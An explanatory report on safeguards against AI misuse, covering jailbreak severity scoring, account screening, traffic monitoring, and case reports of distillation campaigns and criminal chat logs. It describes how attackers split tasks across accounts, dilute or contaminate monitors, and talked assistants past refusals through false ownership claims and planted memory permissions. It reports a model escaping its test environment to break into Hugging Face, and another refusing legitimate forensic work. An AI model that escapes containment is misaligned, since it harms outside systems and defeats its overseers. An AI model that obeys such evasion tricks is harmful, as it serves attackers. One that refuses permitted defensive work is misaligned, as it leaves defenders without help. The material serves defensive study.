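Its later models Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may scan source code for vulnerabilities, while requests to scan compiled programs, write exploits or carry out penetration tests may fall back to Opus 4.8. This favours whoever has the source code, usually the maintainer, although the thief in the earlier example also has a copy. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that security requests trigger this fallback less often in Opus 5 than in Fable 5.

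### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

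| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary tools can do the same | The output speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability | Many types of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
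| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Already public |

The first and third axes involve different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows how to hack, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled the attacker must be at prompting language models.

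The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for instance when a narrow jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever the scores add up to.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

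Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools makes sense, since one that gives attackers nothing new does little harm. But the rating then depends on what other models can do at the time and on who runs the comparison. By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they lacked, so the scale would probably have put it at or near the bottom. Anthropic wrote the first draft of a rule that supports its own side of the June dispute, which is a good reason for outsiders to do the scoring. A rating can also rise without any change in the technique, because a confidential jailbreak becomes easier to discover once somebody posts it.

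### How OpenAI screens GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), all conversations go through the two-stage screen described earlier. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. If the classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the reply while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or blocks it. Ambiguous opening words are less of a problem under this system, because a false alarm that the second check corrects only delays the reply briefly.

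OpenAI also varies its strictness by account. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary that rules out most of the dual-use security work the model normally allows. OpenAI applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. The maintainer and the thief could then get different answers to the same prompt, but only if OpenAI had already judged the thief's account to be higher risk. Anthropic says it also considers account "trust signals" for Opus 5 and 5.5.

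An outside organisation, SecureBio, tested Astra on biology questions with its safeguards active. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include both the model's own refusals and the screen's blocks, so they describe the service as a whole.

They also come from a test set, not live use. OpenAI's evaluation of its own monitor has the same limitation, since it uses deliberately difficult cases. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) predicts that the safeguards will at first cause ordinary users "more friction than we ultimately intend" and may interrupt work with no obvious connection to security, but it gives no rate.

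OpenAI later added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It rates them one level lower for cybersecurity and uses the safeguards it built for the GPT-5.6 family. Luna resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, but OpenAI notes that this may be partly because Luna tends to refuse requests in general, including legitimate ones.

### Access for verified users

Both companies run programmes that loosen the screen for people whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved organisations versions of some Opus models with fewer security restrictions, though Opus 5.5 wasn't included when Anthropic described the rules. Its Life Sciences Verification Program does something similar for organisations doing biological research. The version of Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted went first to the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's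 scheme for defending important software.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has a more permissive tier called Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and ask for access. Each member has to turn on stronger account security. For Astra, OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand it. OpenAI runs a separate programme for eligible life-science organisations.

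OpenAI measured how many security tasks its models completed with and without this access.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for a client (cyber red-teaming) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The models are the same in each pair of columns, so the table gives a fair idea of how much work the standard safeguards withhold from a legitimate but unverified defender. Defenders use a working proof of concept to decide which flaws to repair first. Both models reached 100% on finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities under Daybreak Blue. The tier still has limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks.

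Verification moves some of the risk to the accounts. Someone who takes over a verified account can get answers that the screen would otherwise have refused, and OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for. This risk explains the rule about account security and why neither company switches off monitoring for verified users altogether. OpenAI keeps its monitors running and still blocks the highest-risk requests.

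### The dispute over blocked defenders

Security professionals have objected that guardrails hamper them more than they hamper criminals. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) cites an incident from July 2026. During a test with its guardrails removed, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, its usual cloud-hosted model refused the forensic work, and the company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

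Bianco argues that most firms couldn't have made that switch in the middle of an emergency. Attackers don't have this problem, because they can choose an open-weight model with few restrictions from the start. Bianco thinks defenders used to have a reason to put up with refusals, because hosted models were much better, but open-weight models have now closed most of that gap.

The Hugging Face case shows that a refusal can do harm, but not how often this happens. The refusal may have come from the model's training rather than a prompt screen, in which case a better screen wouldn't have helped.

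The argument about open-weight models is weaker than it appears. If those models are nearly as good as the hosted ones, defenders can keep one ready, and guardrails mostly delay them while they switch. If open-weight models are much worse, guardrails on the best hosted models keep something valuable from attackers, which justifies some inconvenience. Astra's ability to break into well-protected systems suggests that the best hosted models are still worth guarding, at least for the hardest attacks.

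Anthropic replies that it doesn't intend to block most defensive work. It classes incident response, log analysis and taking malware apart as benign, and treats blocks on these as errors caused by the safety margin. But it admits that it prohibits some routine defensive work, such as testing whether an attack can slip past security software, because attackers use the same methods and could do great harm with them. OpenAI concedes that restricting whole accounts is "a coarse tool" and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Both companies direct the people affected to their verification programmes.

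Those programmes resolve much of the objection for a firm that has already joined, but they do little for one that first discovers the problem during a break-in, when it has no time to apply. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse and to have a second model ready, which would be sensible even if the providers cut their false alarms considerably.

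## How API traffic monitoring works and what experiments show

API traffic monitoring is meant to catch misuse that appears only across many exchanges, which prompt screens miss because they check one exchange at a time. For example, a hacker may split a break-in into twenty ordinary programming questions. A rival company may also run a distillation campaign, in which it violates the provider's terms by collecting a million harmless answers to train its own model.

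### From a log to a ban

Monitoring starts with a log of what each account does. The log may contain full prompts and replies, or only each request's time, length, topic and any labels from the prompt screen. The provider also has the account's payment details and network address. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists a huge volume of requests, a narrow range of subjects and highly repetitive prompts as typical signs of a distillation campaign. Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and related network addresses suggest that one organisation controls several accounts.

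The simplest monitor is a rate rule, such as a cap on requests per minute or on blocked requests per week. Rate rules are easy to run and explain, but anyone can stay under a cap by spreading requests across more accounts. The accounts in the campaigns Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges each.

A subtler monitor compares an account's activity with a baseline of normal use and gives the account an outlier score, which measures how far it departs from that baseline. For a simple count, the score can be the number of standard deviations (a common measure of variation) above the average. To compare the meaning of prompts, the provider uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can then measure how far a batch of prompts is from normal ones, or group similar prompts into clusters.

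A high score is a reason to investigate, and a person usually decides what to do next. Microsoft's reviewers can open flagged content only on secured workstations and after a manager approves the request. The provider may then warn the customer, limit the account or close it. Tracing misuse to one user of a customer's product is harder. According to *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)*, Microsoft's detection of potentially abusive users relies on the user information that customers send with their requests.

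### Finding patterns nobody specified

Rate rules and outlier scores require the provider to choose what to measure. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to find uses it had not anticipated. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio embeds and clusters the summaries, and another model gives each cluster a title and description. Analysts browse the descriptions instead of reading conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time.

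When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards clusters that come from too few accounts, and a model removes any cluster whose description reveals private information. Safety investigations skip both steps, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. One investigation found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them.

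Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on Clio's clusters, since these may include innocent users. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is also unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because one conversation doesn't form a cluster.

### Why linking accounts is the hard step

Suppose that a provider tracks a rare type of prompt, and that an ordinary account sends one a month on average. If these prompts arrive independently of one another, the chance that an account sends three or more in a month is

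1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2) ≈ 8%.

An account that sends three is therefore unremarkable. In a service with a million accounts, about 80,000 would send at least three by chance.

Now suppose the provider learns that one organisation controls 400 accounts, each of which sent three prompts. Together they sent 1,200 prompts where 400 would be normal. The standard deviation of the total is √400 = 20, so the excess of 800 is 40 standard deviations, far more than chance could produce. Pooling helps because the excess grows in proportion to the number of accounts, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

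The provider has to pool the right accounts, though. If it pools these 400 with 39,600 ordinary ones, the standard deviation rises to 200 and the same excess is only 4 standard deviations. In a pool of a million accounts, the excess is 0.8 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from normal monthly variation.

The provider needs separate evidence, such as a shared payment card, to link the accounts. Sending three prompts each doesn't distinguish them, because about 61,000 of a million ordinary accounts would also send exactly three, and any 400 of those would also add up to 1,200. Even separate evidence can mislead, since everyone at a university may appear to use the same network address.

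### Unusual use and misuse

A score of 40 standard deviations means that the accounts behave unusually as a group, not that they are doing harm. They might belong to 400 students with the same assignment, in which case the independence assumption would fail because the assignment led to all the prompts.

Research traffic is hard for any monitor to distinguish from misuse. Someone measuring a model's ability at one task may send thousands of similarly worded prompts about it, which matches Anthropic's description of a distillation campaign. A safety researcher may try hundreds of variations on one harmful request, as an attacker would. The provider can ask researchers to register, but it still has to check that they are doing the work they described.

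A reseller's account combines the traffic of many people, so it may be active at all hours and cover every subject. Traffic from authorised and unauthorised resellers can look the same. Anthropic found that one unauthorised network mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Closing such a network also cuts off customers who may not have known that their supplier was breaking the rules.

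Automated agents can trigger false alarms when a provider's baseline is built from human behaviour. An agent repairing software may send hundreds of requests overnight, each repeating the same long instructions. Adding agents to the baseline prevents these false alarms, but the provider may then miss a distillation campaign that behaves like an agent.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for false alarms by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They found them in clusters of job applications, security-related programming questions and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

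### Experiments on detecting model copying

Early research on monitoring dealt with image classifiers, which an attacker can copy by submitting many pictures and recording the labels. *PRADA* (2018) measures the distances between an account's queries and checks whether they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). It detects attacks that mix real pictures with synthetic ones. The attacker can hide by adding useless queries that restore the bell curve, but this raised the number of queries three- to tenfold. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA also misses attacks that use ordinary pictures from another collection.

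PRADA transfers poorly to text. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran it on streams of written queries in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of the harmless users and 49.0% of the attackers, which is no better than chance.

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares a window of 1,500 incoming prompts with batches of normal prompts. It embeds every prompt and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two batches *X* and *Y* differ:

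*D*² = *S*(*X*, *X*) + *S*(*Y*, *Y*) − 2*S*(*X*, *Y*)

*S* is the average similarity between two different prompts, calculated within the first batch, within the second, and across the two. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and *D*² is close to zero. *D*² is larger if the prompts in each batch are more similar to one another than to the prompts in the other batch.

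The detector needs no examples of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared harmless batches with each other 1,000 times and set the threshold so that 5% of those comparisons exceeded it. Only 0.3% of new harmless windows exceeded the threshold, probably because the detector averages each window's score over 20 comparisons, which smooths out chance variation. They then mixed in queries from four published copying methods and adapted older detectors, including Mahalanobis distance, a standard outlier score, to the same test.

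| Detector | Harmless windows flagged | Caught, 5% attacker queries | Caught, 10% | Caught, 25% | Caught, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' detector | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.3% is workable here because the detector classifies windows of 1,500 requests, not single requests. A service with 10 million requests a day would fill about 6,700 windows and get about 20 false alarms. But an alarm on mixed traffic doesn't show which 75 or 150 of the 1,500 requests came from the attacker.

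Making the windows smaller doesn't solve this, because detecting a weak signal takes a large sample, as in the pooling example. On five of the fourteen pairings of attack and normal traffic, the detector caught 74.4% of windows in which attackers sent 5% of the queries when each window held 1,500 prompts, but only 1.2% when each held 100.

Liu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who picks more normal-looking queries. In the one pairing they tried, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%.

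Contaminating the baseline harmed detection much more. When attacker queries made up 5% of the baseline traffic, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and caught only 0.3% of windows containing 5% attacker queries. A campaign that is already running when the provider records its baseline could therefore pass as normal use.

The simulated attackers were fairly easy to recognise. Their queries included medical questions and sentences from Wikipedia, while the campaigns Anthropic reported focused on coding and agent work, which many ordinary customers also do. In several pairings, the attacker's prompts and the normal ones came from different public datasets, so the detector may partly have recognised the dataset, as the probes in Fomin's tests seem to have done. The results are a useful baseline for future detectors, but they probably overstate how well this one would work on a live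 service.

A provider that misses a campaign to copy its model may still be able to recognise the copy. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents such detection as a complement to traffic monitoring, because when attackers spread their queries over many accounts and resellers, no single stream of queries looks like copying.

### Split tasks within one account

Task splitting means dividing a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much this helps an attacker. They collected 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. A weak model without safeguards divided each question into smaller ones, sent these to a strong model and combined the answers. When asked directly, GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly, mostly because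 it refused. The attacker got 50.6% right by splitting them.

When a harmful question is split across several prompts, a screen that reads each prompt separately sees little evidence of misuse. Llama Guard 3 scored an AUC of 0.60 at telling parts of harmful questions from parts of harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training it on examples of split questions raised the AUC to 0.76.

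The researchers then gave the defence a memory of each user's prompts. Keeping only the latest prompts works badly, because an attacker can push the suspicious ones out with harmless questions. If 20 of a user's 400 prompts are parts of a harmful task, the last 100 will contain about five of them. The researchers therefore kept the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history, which could include all 20. This raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Adding many harmless prompts still raised the false-alarm rate considerably.

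Brown and colleagues' simulated attacker mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, as a real attacker might, but unrealistically used only one account. The harmless users were unusually hard to distinguish from the attacker because they also asked about hazardous biology. The researchers report results across a range of thresholds but don't choose an acceptable false-alarm rate.

An alarm also has to come at the right time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests this on about 6,200 records of AI agents' work, in which a language model plays the agent and, in the split tasks, its tools. In one record, the agent commits to sending a fraudulent email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm counts as timely only between those two messages, because before message 25 the agent has drafted the email but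 not committed to sending it, and after message 68 the attacker already has the data.

The best monitors separated split tasks from harmless work well, with an AUC of 0.95, but all 17 set-ups were poor at raising their first alarm within the right period. The benchmark allows false alarms on up to 10% of harmless records, which would be too many if each alarm stopped a customer's job.

### Split tasks across many accounts

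An attacker can evade a monitor that tracks each user separately by splitting the job between accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such an attack to test defences against it. A weaker model gave small, innocent-looking pieces of the job to GPT-5.2 helpers in separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises by itself, but 37% to 40% with the helpers. A monitor that read each account separately caught about 20% of these attacks at modest false-alarm rates.

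The defence first scores every request for suspicion, then embeds it and assigns it to a cluster of similar requests from all accounts. If a cluster collects enough suspicious material, a language model checks whether the most suspicious examples together form one attack. This check is rare, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

When harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 100 to 1, the cluster monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate. At 10 to 1, the cluster monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 75%, at false-alarm rates of about 2% to 3%.

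Memory across accounts helps, but the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a live service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations would mean 147,000 mistakes in every 10 million. At that rate, the monitor is better suited to choosing conversations for closer review than to blocking them.

Six red-teamers who could see the monitor's scores and clusters then attacked it for two months. They found that disguising related requests could spread those requests over several clusters and delay the alarm, so the researchers made the monitor search several related clusters at once. The monitor also caught many ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variations of the same trick even when they switch accounts.

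### A limit on what monitoring can infer

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that analyzing prompts more closely can't fully solve this problem. Suppose three accounts with no visible connection each ask for a different piece of software. They may belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who will combine the pieces. The provider receives the same requests either way, so no analysis of those requests can show which is true.

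The provider can still stop the attack by blocking one necessary piece, but it will also block everyone else who asks for that piece. Suppose that 50 ordinary requests ask for one piece, 20 for another and 10 for the last. The cheapest defence is to block the last piece, at a cost of 10 harmless requests. If the provider is willing to block only five on average, it can stop the attack half of the time. In general, the lowest achievable success rate for an attacker who gets one try is

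1 − *B*/*D*

where *B* is the number of harmless requests the provider is willing to block and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack.

Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks that models refused when asked directly, and on 11,393 look-alikes, which were harmless requests for the same pieces. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of the look-alikes and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. To stop every task, even an ideal defender who knew exactly which piece each request supplied would have had to block 17.5% of the look-alikes.

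The ideal defender did much better when ordinary users kept returning through recognisable accounts while the attacker used new ones. It could then stop every task by blocking about 0.8% of the look-alikes. This advantage disappeared once the attacker could retry after a block. The attacker's success rate rose to 37% after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

A hypothetical defender who knew which accounts shared their answers stopped every task without blocking anyone else. The best practical defence that stayed within both limits let 97.6% of the tasks succeed, and an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' cluster monitor blocked nothing. On unfamiliar kinds of task, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

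The cluster monitor did better in its own test largely because the harmless traffic there was general coding and web work, whereas Sun and colleagues mixed each attack with harmless users' requests for the same things. Live traffic probably falls between the two, depending on how common an attack's individual requests are. Many harmless users ask for help parsing a log file, but there may be almost none asking about an obscure industrial controller.

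Their attacker also has an unusual advantage in getting free accounts that nothing links together. Real accounts cost money and leave payment and network traces. A provider can make accounts harder to get by checking identities, which would do more to stop attackers from splitting a task across accounts than further improving prompt screening would.

### Privacy and zero retention

A provider that pools evidence over weeks must keep what people write, or at least a summary of it. Summaries only partly protect privacy. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio loaded with artificial medical conversations. An attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and who could add conversations to the data, identified the person's illness in up to 65% of cases. The success rate fell as the number of other conversations grew.

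Anthropic responded that it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. Outside auditors it had commissioned were later unable to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors didn't consider an attacker who plants conversations. Their attack matters most when a company publishes its summaries. Safety investigations reduce privacy more directly, because staff may read the actual conversations.

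Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction individually. These systems can't detect a harmful task split into parts that each look harmless. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results under such contracts, so it can count how often an account is flagged, but the count leaves out any part of a task that the classifiers didn't flag.

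Anthropic decided that this was too little for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that since 9 June 2026 the company has kept prompts and replies for 30 days, even for most customers who otherwise have zero retention. By default, no employee can read them. A few approved reviewers may open flagged material, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Thirty days is enough to catch someone who sends hundreds of variations of a jailbreak in an afternoon. But a thief who asks one modest question a day would never have more than about 30 on file, unless some were flagged for longer storage.

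OpenAI and Anthropic are developing systems that monitor activity across requests without giving their staff access to the text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* describes OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing. The customer either stores the content or holds the encryption keys, and automated checks return only limited safety signals. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the data in the customer's cloud storage. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

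Alarms from Anthropic's system go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. This arrangement suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen password, since the bank wants to stop the misuse and knows its own staff. It is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because the alarms then go to the culprit.

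## Case reports of misuse campaigns

Most of those experiments used simulated attackers, and the researchers knew which traffic came from them. Case reports describe real campaigns and are usually written by the company that found them. These reports are the best evidence of what attackers do in practice, but they cover only attackers who were caught.

### The distillation campaigns of February 2026

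In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of querying Claude in bulk to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so, according to Anthropic, the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large networks of accounts.

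| Company | Exchanges | What the campaign was after | What tied it to the company, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe versions of political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent work, coding, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
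| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek's accounts were the easiest to link because they sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Moonshot's were harder to link because it used several types of account and several routes to the model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch is consistent with wanting the best available answers, but it is weak evidence of misuse on its own because legitimate customers also try new models.

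DeepSeek is the best known of the three but accounts for only about 1% of the exchanges. A large evaluation of Claude could produce 150,000 exchanges, so the volume is weak evidence of DeepSeek's purpose. The content is better evidence, because DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers. That reasoning is useful as training data but not much use for measuring how good Claude is.

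### What a limit per account can do

The February average was about 670 exchanges per account (16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts). One programmer with a busy coding agent could send that many in a few days, so a per-account cap low enough to interfere with the campaigns would also block some of Anthropic's legitimate heavy users.

The number of accounts a campaign needs is its total exchanges divided by the cap per account. If Anthropic had capped every account at 335 exchanges, half the average, the three companies would have needed about 48,000 accounts instead of 24,000. That would have raised their costs, but one proxy network was already running more than 20,000 accounts at once and replacing those that Anthropic closed.

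The figures behind the average also vary widely. Anthropic writes that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which works out to an average of more than 3,400 exchanges per account. The follow-up, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives enough detail about four later campaigns to estimate daily rates.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
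| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have badly hampered the campaigns in the top two rows but, going by these averages, would not have affected the other two.

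The Moonshot campaign would also have been hard to spot by its content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently sent Claude the requests of people who thought they were using its own model, Kimi, gave them Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Because the prompts were real users' questions, a detector that compares traffic with normal use, like the one Liu and colleagues built, would have found little unusual. Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with some users of coding tools. The forwarded requests included customers' secrets, such as live passwords for a Russian government database.

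### How the labs adapted

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba alone, about nine times the February total for all three companies. These figures can't show whether copying grew that much or Anthropic became better at recognising it.

When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since different labs often buy from the same proxy services. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting against all of them, and it can require proof of identity from accounts that look like resellers.

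Another lab tested the safeguards by sending more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get Claude to reveal its private reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An attacker with thousands of disposable accounts can keep going despite that many refusals.

Zhipu wanted Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, but Anthropic says the model's stricter safeguards degraded its attempts until the company gave up. Zhipu's staff moved to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. This is one of the few cases in which a guardrail visibly changed an attacker's plans, although it shifted the problem to other models instead of ending it.

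Providers therefore have a reason to share information. A joint advisory on distillation from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) describes labs that spread their requests over several providers and switch routes automatically when one blocks a request. It advises companies to match up activity across providers and cloud platforms, and to watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. It also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which would harm any honest customer suspected by mistake.

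A company can copy a model without using the provider's service itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had collected them from ordinary people using Claude through other companies' products. The original traffic is ordinary customer use, and the misuse happens later, outside the provider's systems, so the provider's monitoring can't detect it. Anthropic's other defence is to show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

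### Checking the accusations

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been victims of copying, according to Lawfare. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) blames companies and researchers around the world and describes one campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to get Gemini to expose its full reasoning in other languages. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't name the attacker or say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how many prompts were answered before Google detected the attack. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes the report as a self-assessment in which Google is both victim and hero.

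The American government has backed the companies' accusations. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly Chinese actors of copying American models through proxy accounts. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had targeted Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers found the evidence lacking, and that some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.

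The security agencies' advisory followed in September. It names six companies, including StepFun, which doesn't appear in Anthropic's accounts, and calls distillation the core of their strategy. But it mostly gives conclusions, and some of the details that can be checked are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions of V3, but not within the period the advisory gives.

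The claims about Moonshot have a similar problem. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report from the same month says that the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models. The report describes Zhipu as the lab that tried Fable. Neither document explains the difference. Moonshot may have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, or the agencies may have information that Anthropic left out.

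Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. In its February post, it argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. The accused also have more at stake now, since Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in April that would allow sanctions on those responsible.

It seems well established that somebody queried these models on a huge scale to copy them, since several competing companies have reported it. The case against each named lab rests mainly on metadata that Anthropic describes but hasn't published. Publishing it might expose individuals and show others what to hide. A denial would be just as hard to check, because the labs' training data is also secret. It is least certain how much the copying contributed to the labs' finished models.

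### The logs that criminals left behind

Security researchers sometimes obtain attackers' own records of misuse. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini record their sessions on the user's machine. Cisco Talos collected such records from people it considered malicious. Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* that the owners had accidentally exposed them online.

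Talos published its study on 4 August 2026. It does not give the number of logs or the period they cover, and its case studies rarely identify the tool or model involved. At least one operation dates from 2026. The study can therefore show that a method worked, but not how often it worked or whether it works on a current model.

Talos found that operators often just claimed to own the system they were attacking. Others described their work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty. Some split a job across sessions and files, and some wrote a general permission into the assistant's saved memory so they didn't have to justify themselves again. Talos found none of the elaborate disguises that bounty hunters use, and concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection".

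| Operation | How the model responded | What the operator had by then |
|---|---|---|
| A tool for flooding websites with traffic | Objected repeatedly, but only after building the basic tool | Apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
| Bulk email to people who hadn't asked for it | Called it "phishing-adjacent", then gave way when the operator claimed the recipients as old users | A system for tens of millions of contact records |
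| Attacks on apps inside Telegram | Refused, so the operator switched to an uncensored model | A stolen database of more than 1,300 users |
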